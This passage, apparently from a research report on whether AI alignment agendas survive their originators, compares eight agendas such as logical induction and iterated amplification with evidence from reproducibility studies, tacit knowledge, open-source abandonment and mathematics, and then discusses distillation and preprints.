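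*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders buy and sell shares while a theorem prover slowly outputs more proven statements. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

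This criterion has many consequences. Suppose a simple program lists an endless series of provable statements, but the market prices each new one at 80 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. It would never risk more than 80 cents, and its profits would grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices of such statements must approach $1, often long before anyone has proved them. By a similar argument, the market eventually gives about a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is a 7.

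*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that an algorithm can satisfy the logical induction criterion, gives full proofs in an appendix of about 50 pages, and ends with a list of open questions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main definitions and results more briefly. A mathematician could check this work without speaking to Scott Garrabrant, who soon began writing about broader questions in *Embedded Agency*.

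Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is impractical. It wastes computing power, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it has no way to select which questions are worth working on. They hoped others would use the theory as a model of an ideal reasoner, for example in game theory and economics.

Some later work addresses neighbouring questions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with decisions, which logical induction leaves out. It requires an agent to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and to follow those whose predictions of high reward prove correct. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) covers how to bet on statements that no finite check can settle. Checking such a statement on larger and larger ranges of numbers isn't enough. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every other" is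 true of the numbers up to a hundred or a billion, but false of all numbers. Neither paper is clearly a continuation of the 2016 work, since logical uncertainty is a much older subject.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends logical induction to mathematicians who are new to the field. His example involves two programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program that requires a proof either finds one in time or does not, but a logical inductor could gradually raise its probability that the other program will cooperate. Garrabrant's team hoped for this kind of use in 2016, but ten years later Levine describes it only in outline. The open problem at the end of his section is about how long the proofs of cooperation need to be, rather than about logical induction. Other researchers have already checked proofs of that kind by computer.

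The theory has therefore lasted as a reference point, and an outsider can learn it from the published record. But there is much less sign of a growing research programme. One reason may be that the paper largely succeeded. It showed what a good solution would look like, and the remaining problems were either very hard or no longer about logical uncertainty.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano worked out iterated amplification in a series of blog posts, and Ajeya Cotra wrote a separate exposition of it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei presented it in a 2018 paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted to train a model on tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge, so they built up the training signal by combining answers to easier questions.

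*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version. A person answers a question with help from a model M, a combination the overview calls Amp(M). M is then trained to imitate Amp(M), which improves M enough to help the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If the person asks M ten smaller questions each time, then after three rounds one answer from M replaces up to 1,000 answers from the original M. This assumes that M imitates Amp(M) accurately and that hard questions can be broken down into easy ones.

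The 2018 experiments used algorithmic tasks, which have clear steps, so they could show that the training works but could not test whether the second assumption holds for the questions people care about. The hope that the procedure would produce a trustworthy system was less precise than the procedure itself. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and has since concentrated on other problems.

Much of the idea survived under other names. Many of the 11 proposals in the 2020 overview use the amplification framework, and one adds a step in which Amp(M) inspects M as training changes it. Overman and Bayati list amplification as one branch of scalable oversight, the search for ways for weaker but trustworthy overseers to supervise stronger systems, alongside recursive reward modelling, which also divides a hard judgement into easier ones. People who continued the team's 2018 experiments are much harder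 to find.

AI debate and amplification both came from OpenAI in the same year, each with a paper. Debate led to a series of successors, while amplification mostly became background for later work. Their formats were much the same, so something else must explain the difference, and Irving's long involvement with debate is a likely candidate.

### Other reasons an agenda can end

Papers therefore do not guarantee that someone will continue an agenda, but they do seem to help strangers reuse part of the work. Overman and Bayati could take a formula from 2019, list its faults and improve it, which would have been much harder if the definition had changed from one post to the next. The fourth premise is plausible if it means that a formal record fills some gaps, but false if it means that filling them is enough to keep an agenda going. The other explanations for an agenda's end are unrelated to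 its record.

People may have understood the agenda and thought it was wrong or unpromising. Turner asked LessWrong readers for objections to impact measures, and his copy of the question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, quotes Oliver Habryka's explanation of a grant to Turner. Habryka thought such work was "very unlikely" to bring much concrete progress on what he saw as the core problems, and said that several other researchers agreed. On LessWrong, under *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a commenter argued that an agent has to notice poisonous gas in a room but ignore countless changes that don't matter, and that it may be impossible to tell these apart without some knowledge of what people value. The commenter thought this was not fatal, provided that building an impact measure was still easier than teaching an AI human values in general.

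Objections like this are evidence against poor legibility, because the commenter plainly understood the proposal. Asking people who declined to work on an agenda to describe it can show whether they misunderstood it or expected it to fail. The written record was clear enough if they describe the agenda correctly and then explain why it would fail, but it may be at fault if they reject something the originator never proposed.

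Language models also changed which problems seemed urgent. Turner wrote in 2024 that he had expected advanced AI to come from robots and agents trained by trial and error. A cleaning robot that runs on a language model would surely know that its owner doesn't want broken vases, though it might still break some through clumsiness. He thought AUP might still help make such agents check with people before doing anything drastic, or that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

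If language models caused the decline, interest should have fallen at about the same time in every agenda that assumed the older kind of agent, however clear its record was. Agendas with clear records should have adapted better if legibility was the cause. The use of AUP's penalty to supervise language models slightly supports the legibility explanation, but a fair test would also need to include the agendas that nobody adapted.

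A third explanation is a lack of money and jobs. Habryka wrote that the grant endorsed how Turner did research, not his research direction. Such funding follows the person, so the agenda loses it when that person changes subject, and nobody else can inherit it. Grant applications and job offers would be the evidence to check. If several qualified people applied to continue an agenda and were turned down, the written record was good enough to attract them. If a funder offered the money and a competent researcher gave up after six months of reading, the record looks much worse.

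An agenda might also need a rare skill. The stranger test can partly distinguish this from poor legibility. If a reader can't say what the next step is, the written record is probably bad. If they state it correctly but then get nowhere, they may lack the originator's ability, or they may lack tacit knowledge, things the originator knows how to do but never wrote down. Comparing that reader with someone equally able who has spent months working with the originator would help tell these apart. If only the second person makes progress, what the reader lacked can be taught and was missing from the record. If both fail, the work may depend on one person's talent, or the problem may be too hard.

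### Eight agendas compared

The table below compares these three agendas with the five from the previous sections. "Continuation" means work by people other than the originator, including work they did with the originator.

| Agenda | Form of the originator's record | Exactness of the problem | Originator's availability | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Posts, then a paper | Loose at first, with an exact theorem by 2025 | Still working on it | A reconstruction, full proofs and some related research |
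| Preference synthesis | Posts | No agreed test of success | Moved to a company | None found |
| Updateless decision theory | Posts | Exact formula, but a dispute over the right choice | Still posting, on other subjects | Several related theories and papers |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Posts and papers | Exact definitions and proofs | Still working on it | Joint work and teaching material |
| Obfuscated arguments | Post | Informal in 2020, mathematical by 2024 | Changed jobs, but commented on later work | A theorem, a correction and a new protocol |
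| Attainable utility preservation | Posts, papers, code and a thesis | Exact penalty, but no agreed meaning of "impact" | Changed subject, still in the field | Others reuse and generalise the penalty |
| Logical induction | Papers with full proofs | Exact criterion | Changed subject | Reference point, with work on neighbouring questions |
| Iterated amplification | Blog posts and a paper | Exact procedure, informal safety argument | Changed jobs and subject | Part of later work on scalable oversight |

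Three originators left only posts, and others continued two of their three agendas. The other five originators each wrote at least one paper, and all five of their agendas had some continuation. But the difference comes from a single agenda. If the format made no difference and exactly one of the eight agendas was going to lack a successor, there would be a three-in-eight chance that it was one of those recorded only in posts.

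The result also depends on what counts as continuing an agenda. Reusing AUP's penalty is much less than taking over Turner's agenda. Under a stricter definition, the three agendas in this section would all look like failures, and the best example of continuation in the table would probably be obfuscated arguments, which began as a forum post. The posts would then seem to have done better than the papers.

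A larger sample of the same kind would not help much, because authors choose their format. A precise problem is easier to write a paper about and easier for a stranger to pick up, so papers and successors would tend to appear together even if papers had no effect. Successors can also be the ones who write the papers. The obfuscated arguments problem has papers because people continued it, so anyone who classified the agenda by its record today would credit the papers with attracting the people who wrote them.

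The eight agendas are also in this report because people still talk about them. An agenda that disappeared after six confusing posts would be the best evidence that forum records are hard to continue, but people are unlikely to notice one. The three new cases also have the same limit as the earlier ones, because every originator was apparently still reachable.

A better study would start from a full list of agendas in a given year, such as the roughly 70 in Arb Research's review of 2025. Somebody would rate each agenda's record before knowing the outcome, then wait several years to see which originators stopped and who took over. The list would include agendas that were later forgotten, but authors would still have chosen their own formats. To address that, a funder could randomly select half of a group of forum agendas, pay for papers on them, and follow both halves. Even 70 agendas might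 be too few, because only some originators will stop in any five years.

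## Evidence from other fields on work whose author is gone

Studies in other fields can test some of what the eight alignment agendas could not. Most have much larger samples, and in one the originators had died and could not be consulted. Each study covers only part of succession. Some measure whether a stranger can repeat one result, and others measure whether anybody takes over a project or a field.

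### Reproducing papers without their code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers 255 machine learning papers that Edward Raff tried to reimplement between 2012 and 2017. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed a new algorithm. Raff wrote all the code himself, apart from standard libraries. He excluded papers if he had seen their authors' code before succeeding, or if he knew the authors well. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on the numbers. For example, if a paper reported that its method was 700 times faster than another, 300 times was close enough.

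He reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%). He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. The percentages below come from his counts for some of these features.

| Feature of the paper | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| Readings he needed before he could implement the method | One: 100%. Two or three: 90%. Four or five: 58%. Six or more: 19% |
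| Emphasis | Empirical: 83%. Balanced: 71%. Theory: 37% |
| Settings of the algorithm (hyperparameters) | Specified: 72%. Not specified: 38% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in steps) | Close to real code: 82%. Fairly complete: 66%. Terse: 40%. None: 73% |
| Authors' own code | Released: 68%. Not released: 59% (not a significant difference) |
| Venue | Journal: 65%. Conference: 61% (not a significant difference) |

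The number of readings was the strongest predictor, but it is partly circular, since anyone would reread a paper that they couldn't get to work. More surprisingly, papers with no pseudocode did much better than papers with terse pseudocode, perhaps because authors who leave it out explain the method properly in another way. Papers with more equations per page did worse, and Raff found that more equations went with poor readability rather than with harder algorithms. The papers he found hardest to read were three to six pages shorter on average than the others, and he suspected that page limits, which forum posts don't have, had forced authors to cut details.

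The theory papers' poor results count somewhat against the idea that a formal record is enough. But all of these papers proposed an algorithm, and success meant getting it to run. Someone who wanted to extend a theorem might well have found the theory papers more useful. Raff never used the authors' code, so he shows only that authors who release code don't write noticeably more reproducible papers, not how much the code itself would help. The sample included just seven technical reports and two workshop papers, and no blog or forum posts, so it hardly tests informal publication.

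Raff had emailed authors with questions about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply (85%), but only one of the 24 for which he didn't (4%). These 50 papers were probably harder than the rest, because Raff seems to have written mainly when he was stuck, often in search of a missing step or setting. The 4% is therefore weak evidence that a paper is useless without its author. Of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact, he reproduced 139 (68%). Altogether, he reproduced 140 of 229 papers (61%) without hearing from an author.

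So the large gap is among difficult papers, and even there the replies may not explain all of it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a conference's reproducibility programme, notes that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. It adds that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar gain from involving the original authors. Raff thought a reply might simply have motivated him to keep trying.

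Raff also took the result as an argument for "living" papers, which authors update in response to readers' questions. Authors can already do this with forum posts, though many don't. A forum record whose definitions are scattered over several posts and comments probably resembles Raff's difficult papers more than his easy ones. If so, losing its author would matter more than Raff's overall figures suggest.

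All of this depends on one man's skills and patience. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms, for which he could also consult lecture notes. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off, so he might eventually have reproduced some of the 93 he failed to reproduce. He did not record why each attempt failed, but from memory he blamed unclear notation, missing steps, mathematics left to the reader, and small unstated details that turned out to matter. He rarely suspected that the results were false.

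Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on this scale. *Position* (September 2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, still uses Raff's study as its example. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reports a smaller count from a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. The volunteers had both the code and the data in 28 attempts, and in 10 of those they reproduced the paper only in part. They fully reproduced the other 64% or so, almost the same as Raff's rate, even though he worked without the code. The two figures are not really comparable, because *CORE-Bench* required all of a paper's main claims to hold and Raff required three-quarters. Still, having the code and data did not guarantee that the volunteers could reproduce a result, and checking a result is the simplest way to continue someone's work.

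### Learning to build a laser

Some of Raff's failures came from details that an author could have written down in a sentence. Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem because the author may not know there is anything to write down.

The best-known study is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974). A TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The hard part of building one is getting an even electrical discharge through the gas instead of an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

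Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, phone calls or people who moved between laboratories. In four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped, someone had worked at the other laboratory for a while. The teacher also needed experience building a laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

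Part of the explanation is that scientists withheld information. A member of the original laboratory said that an article always contained enough to prove you had done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". University groups saw one another as competitors, and some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. Krueger's complaint about a "moat" around forum research is similar but milder.

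But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which scientists at the time thought quite insignificant, and a visitor noticed it only because of his own earlier experience. With the electrodes, precision seemed to matter but did not. One laboratory passed on their shape as a set of equations, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both kinds worked perfectly well. In this case the equations were less helpful than a less formal description because they were more exact than they needed to be.

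Collins did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from the literature. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and when Collins wrote, one American laboratory was trying to follow it. The laboratory began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. In a later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins stated the finding more strongly, saying that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had one.

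In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes measurements made at Moscow State University of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after it is set ringing. He reports that Western groups could not repeat them for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

It is debatable how far this applies to alignment theory. Collins thought that all knowledge has a tacit part, including algebra, where a student has to learn what counts as the same *x*. But he admitted that he had chosen an unusually suitable example, a new experimental technique, and that in other studies theorists reported learning little outside formal channels. McAllister could apparently write out updateless decision theory from Wei Dai's posts, and a proof doesn't require anyone to machine electrodes, as the laser did. But theorists also leave out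 things that have become obvious to them, like the missing word "heuristic" in the 2025 debate paper, which Irving was available to explain. A dozen laboratories came to share the missing knowledge about the laser, so no single departure could have destroyed it, whereas an independent researcher who works alone may be the only person who knows what their posts leave out.

### Abandoned software projects

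Software offers a closer parallel to taking over an agenda, because a new maintainer inherits the whole project and has to decide what to do next. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly edit code. They estimated each project's "truck factor", the number of developers who would have to quit (or be hit by a truck) before the project was in serious trouble. To do this, they counted the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

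A project counted as abandoned if every core developer had made their last change at least a year before the project's most recent one. This happened to 315 projects (16%). Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning at least one new developer did enough work to become a core developer. Usually only one person did, and in 64% of cases that person emerged within a year. After that, the chances of a new core developer emerging fell quickly.

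The other 59% of projects died even though they were popular and anybody could run their public code and read the history of changes, which suggests that a complete record is not enough. Avelino and colleagues read the project descriptions to check whether these projects were simply finished, and found only one that its developers called complete. The surviving projects were slightly smaller and somewhat younger when they lost their core developers, with a median age of three years compared with four for those that died.

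In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. In 41% they were all newcomers, and the remaining 7% had both. So newcomers alone rescued about 52 of the 315 abandoned projects, or one in six. Some of these newcomers may already have known the program well, since people can use a program for years before changing its code.

The team emailed the new core developers and got 33 answers. The most common reason for taking over was that they were using the software themselves (17 people). When asked what had helped, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and only two mentioned clean, well-designed code. Documentation was not a separate category, though four people mentioned sound engineering practices, which might include it. The most common obstacle was lack of time (seven people), followed by not having permission to change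 the main copy of the code (five). Four had to avoid breaking things for existing users, and another four said nothing had got in their way.

The survey reached only people who succeeded, not those who opened the code, understood nothing and gave up, so it is bound to understate how much a bad record hurts. And if a friendly owner helped the newcomer, the owner was still around. *Myth* (2024), a paper on losing core developers, cites an earlier study of 18 open-source projects in which 45% of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

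These maintainers took over projects mainly because they needed them for their jobs, but few people need a theory of abstraction for theirs. The adaptation of Turner's penalty for supervising language models may be an exception, since it met a practical need. Taking over is easier on a forum in one respect, because a successor needs no permission to write a new post, and changing a definition in it won't break anyone's existing program.

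### After the death of a leading scientist

The strongest evidence on authors who certainly could not be consulted comes from biomedical research. For *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin selected 12,935 elite life scientists for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 of the deaths were sudden.

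The team then identified each scientist's subfields by taking the papers he or she had published as senior author in the last five years of life and running an algorithm that finds articles on similar subjects from their keywords, titles and abstracts. The algorithm doesn't use citations or collaborations, so it can find work by people who studied the same subject but had no connection to the scientist. For comparison, the team matched these subfields with those of similar stars who had not died. If publication changed in the first group but not in the second, the death was the likely cause.

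After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the scientist published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated an average increase of 8.6% for this second group. The extra articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They came mostly from people who had been working in other fields, not from the star's existing rivals, and they built on different earlier research.

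Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive. The stars do not seem to have kept people out by controlling grants or journals. After the stars died, their collaborators sometimes did keep outsiders out. Fewer entered when the collaborators formed a close group or were in a position to limit access to funding or publication.

The subject outlived its leader, but the newcomers took it in new directions rather than carrying out the dead scientist's plans. The collaborators, who presumably knew those plans best, did less than before. So a subfield can flourish while its originator's own agenda ends. For a successor who wants to complete the original programme, that is a failure, even if science as a whole is better off.

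The study also doesn't show that alignment agendas would attract new people if their originators left. The scientists in it had published 138 papers on average and had each received about $16.6 million in grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Many others had the money and training to move into their areas. Few people work on natural abstractions, and there is no sign that many others are waiting for Wentworth to leave. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Much of alignment theory looks more like pure mathematics in this respect. The findings also can't show whether publication format matters, since all 452 scientists published in journals.

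### Jaffe and Quinn on unproved claims

Mathematicians have argued about what sort of record attracts successors. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn divided mathematics into two stages. In the "theoretical" stage, people have insights, make conjectures and sketch reasons for believing them. In the "rigorous" stage, they correct these ideas and prove them. Jaffe and Quinn compared these stages to theory and experiment in physics, and thought mathematics needed both.

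Mathematicians did not object to speculation when everybody recognised it as speculation. The Weil conjectures came with an outline of how to approach them, and other mathematicians celebrated the eventual proof as a major achievement. Daniel Gorenstein drew up a programme for classifying the finite simple groups and handed out pieces of it to an informal team. In these cases the record set a goal, and whoever reached it could still get the main credit.

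When someone claims to have proved a result but publishes only an outline, readers cannot tell which parts are reliable, and students may imitate the style without having the intuition behind it. Jaffe and Quinn also thought that such claims could create a "dead area", because mathematicians do not usually give credit twice for the same result. Someone who does the work of proving a famous conjecture becomes famous, unless the theorem has already been announced, in which case they have only filled in somebody else's details. So people avoid the problem, and the missing proof often arrives much later, as a by-product of work on another subject.

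Jaffe and Quinn's examples go back to Henri Poincaré, whose 1895 paper founded algebraic topology. They write that he "claimed too much, proved too little", and that the field took fifteen or twenty years to get going. Jaffe had this problem himself in 1973, when two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result that he and his colleagues were working on. Jaffe's group stopped work and resumed only two years later, when no proof had appeared. The group eventually found two proofs, and Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

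Another example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem, which says that a large class of three-dimensional spaces has a particular kind of geometric structure. Thurston never fully published his proof, and Jaffe and Quinn wrote that for many investigators the claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

They proposed that authors label conjectures as conjectures and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves them. Under their proposal, people could still circulate announcements informally, but journals should publish an announcement only as the summary of a full paper already accepted for publication. They also wanted everyone to keep refereed publication distinct from "a posting on a bulletin board".

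The evidence for all this is a set of stories that Jaffe and Quinn chose. Algebraic topology, for example, might have started slowly because it was difficult. The argument about credit is more convincing than the history because it explains why a competent person who fully understands a gap may still decide not to fill it.

### Thurston's reply

Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), answered with two episodes from his own career. He thought mathematicians produce human understanding, which a list of proved theorems measures poorly. Specialists in the same subfield can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour in a lecture, or fifteen to twenty pages in a paper that takes hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and ask questions, but a writer has to put the idea into formal language and hope the reader can recover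 it.

Thurston's first subject was foliations, which are, roughly, ways of dividing a space into layers. The field was popular when he entered it as a graduate student. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, wrote what he called "respectable papers" and published at least the most important results. Within a couple of years, people started to leave. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to keep out of foliations because he was cleaning it out. Graduate students stopped studying it. He did not think the field had run out of problems, and believed that neighbouring areas would have progressed much faster if people had stayed.

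He gave two reasons. First, his papers followed the conventional, forbidding style and assumed background that few readers had, so newcomers struggled to learn the proofs of the main theorems. Second, he had assumed that other people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed credit for proving theorems of their own.

When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead wrote notes for a graduate course and tried to put his real thoughts into them. He sent copies to a few people, others wrote to ask for them, and eventually he was mailing new instalments to about 1,200 people every couple of months. Groups around the world ran seminars on the notes. They told him the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that they had spent three weeks working out the details of one section and would have liked more explanation. He also gave many talks, and found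 that parts of his proof that took two minutes to explain to topologists could take an hour to explain to analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts.

Thurston's subject grew, and *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020), a survey of his results and their influence, has a section on later proofs of conjectures that he had posed or that relied heavily on his work.

By Thurston's account, his refereed papers drove people out of one field, while his informal notes drew people into another. Jaffe and Quinn thought the same three-dimensional work kept people away because it left a proof unfinished. Both accounts could be right, since they may describe different people. A student who wanted to learn the geometry had the notes and a seminar to read them in. Someone whose career depended on proving a major theorem might have seen little reward in completing a proof already credited to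 Thurston.

Thurston's comparison is not a fair test of format either. He was older and better known by the time he wrote the notes, and the new subject may have been richer. His ideas also spread in person as well as through the notes. He taught the subject himself, and mathematicians at Orsay, near Paris, first heard about his work from a colleague who invited him to speak. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Dennis Sullivan later explained one of Thurston's discoveries to them through "some very convincing drawings" and introduced them to the programme on three-dimensional spaces.

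The two sides disagree about format but agree more about credit. An unproved claim can deter successors because its author has already taken credit for work that nobody has done, and a series of finished theorems can deter them because it leaves too little to do. Successors need to see something worthwhile that is still open. In alignment, the obfuscated arguments post resembles one of Jaffe and Quinn's success stories, because Barnes and Christiano presented the problem as unsolved and others could earn credit for theorems about it. Logical induction looks a little like foliations, because it had powerful results with full proofs but few people continued the work. A forum post that announces a theorem with only a sketch of the proof risks discouraging others from working on the problem, and Wentworth's posts came close to this where they cited results as stronger than they were.

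In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn welcomed Thurston's remarks about credit but thought he was generalising from his own extraordinary ability. One commenter had said that unreliable literature hurts everybody who works away from the main centres of research. Jaffe and Quinn replied that "away" should include time as well as space, since later generations also have to use the work. They accepted that a formal paper is a poor introduction to a subject but considered it at least a last resort for someone trying to learn. The seminar groups who lost three weeks to one section of Thurston's notes could write and tell him so, and hope for a better explanation in the next instalment. A group that gets stuck on the same section now has only the notes and whatever others have written about them since.

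## Making a forum record usable by strangers

When readers get stuck on a forum post, someone else may be able to explain it better, and alignment researchers have tried to organise this kind of help. They have also put posts on preprint servers, started a journal and used language models for some of the reading. Most of these efforts make the existing text easier to use, but few recover anything the author left out.

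### Distillation

"Research Debt", a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, gives the usual argument for distillation. If a researcher explains an idea badly, every reader has to work out what it means separately, whereas writing a better explanation takes the same effort however many people read it. If a rewrite takes 100 hours and saves each reader 20, five readers are enough to recover the time spent on it.

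This argument applies better to teaching than to continuing someone else's work. A research agenda that has stopped may only ever have one or two serious readers, and then the rewrite takes more time than it saves. It may still be worth writing, because those readers might otherwise give up, but nobody can tell in advance whether they exist.

John Wentworth argued in *Call For Distillers* (2022) that alignment research needs distillers. He thought many technical alignment researchers were "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their results, and used his own work as an example. He had taken about two months to turn the rough mathematics of abstractions as redundant information into a post. He did not think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

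Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller reads published work and adds examples, motivation and the intuition behind the mathematics. An adjunct distiller works with a researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what those researchers are thinking and why.

An adjunct is much more useful to a successor than an independent distiller, who has only the public record. The distiller can collect the definitions in one place but has to guess which claims the author has quietly dropped, while an adjunct can ask. After a year of this, the adjunct is also someone a successor can turn to if the originator is gone, and may be the best candidate to take over. Wentworth's example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas by Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, probably aiming to do technical research himself later. But an adjunct has to start while the originator is still working,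 and Wentworth expected that the hard part would be finding a researcher to work with.

There was some demand for distillers. One commenter was looking for them and was happy to pay. Another compared the adjunct role to an infra-Bayesianism job that Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had recently advertised.

Contests and courses followed. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week course led by Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall, who wanted three to five groups of three or four people for the trial run. Participants would spend two weeks on what makes a distillation useful, one on understanding difficult material, two on writing and one on reviewing how it went. One applicant found the start too theoretical and wanted to write something in the first week. The three weeks set aside for understanding and writing are probably enough to explain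 a single result, but Chan, Lang and Jenner needed months for Wentworth's agenda. MATS, a research training programme, also added distillation to its activities.

A LessWrong user who later reviewed Wentworth's post thought that some of the resulting distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and had started to flinch at seeing "distillation" in a title. Writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so many of the writers were beginners, and their work lowered the average quality. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had asked for people who would train as distillers, whereas a contest mostly produces distillations. This is one reader's impression, but the explanation is plausible. Uneven distillations give a successor even more to read if they can't tell which ones are good.

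Some researchers doubted that distillation was separate from original research. One commented that a person who tries to explain a result may discover that it is wrong. This happened with natural abstractions, where summarising the agenda exposed gaps in the theory. Another commenter thought "dilution" was closer to the right name, because he could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers needed the missing steps. Brittany Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism supplies such steps by reviewing ordinary reinforcement learning first.

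### Preprints

In 2022, a post on the Alignment Forum argued that many forum posts could easily go on arXiv, where more people would read and build on them. Its author thought submission could take less than an hour if the post already looked like a paper. A commenter with 28 papers on arXiv said it usually took them less than 15 minutes. Other commenters described less encouraging experiences.

| Forum work | Extra work for the preprint | Result |
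|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it) | About 100 hours | On arXiv, with 57 citations by the time of the comment |
| A series on modelling the risks of advanced AI | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 | On arXiv |
| Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations | 89 hours by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by David Manheim | On arXiv |
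| Neel Nanda's post on grokking (a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data) | About $200 for typesetting | arXiv rejected two versions |
| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | He hired someone to convert it | arXiv rejected it |

Rice guessed that he had spent less than 20 hours writing the original post, not counting the reading and thinking he had already done for a related project. He logged 89 hours on turning it into a paper. Manheim, who had pushed for the preprint, was surprised that the total came to about 150 hours with his own contribution. He thought a lot of that time had improved the piece, because it went into writing more and adding figures and citations, but that switching to a scholarly style and adjusting the margins had not helped. Some of the 89 hours therefore went into writing that was missing from the post, and that someone continuing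 the work might want.

If 5% of the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts in the 2022 count deserved the same treatment, that would be 107 posts. At 89 hours each, they would take about 9,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. At 150 hours each, they would take about nine years. The 5% is invented and the hours come from one conceptual post, so these totals only give an idea of the scale. Volunteers are unlikely to do this much work, but a small paid team could finish it in a few years.

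The team would still have to rewrite posts, not just convert them to PDFs. If an agenda's definitions change over forty posts, they will change in the PDFs too. A single paper that uses one definition throughout would help far more, but whoever writes it has to know which definition the author ended up with.

The rejections were hard to predict. Nanda first submitted a PDF printout of his post, which arXiv rejected as a "Blog post", a type of content it does not accept. One of arXiv's moderators had apparently liked the content, so commenters blamed the formatting, but arXiv also rejected the properly typeset version. Nanda and several co-authors, including Lawrence Chan, later turned the work into a conference paper, which is on arXiv. Byrnes got no explanation for his rejection. He suspected the layout, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects, and put his series on OSF, a general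 research repository, instead. Yet arXiv accepted the series on modelling risks, which had no academic typesetting and used screenshots for diagrams.

One commenter advised against submitting work that took less than about 300 hours, because it might annoy the moderators. Rice's post took less time than that, even including the conversion.

A researcher can also post a preprint without having read the literature. Manheim regretted posting a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" because he hadn't realised that work by Christiano and others had already superseded it.

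arXiv has since become stricter. Under a rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), survey articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before their authors can submit them. The Decoder reported that authors have to provide proof of acceptance, and that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. Moderators could previously accept such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. It quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers, particularly those with no new results, "fast and easy to write".

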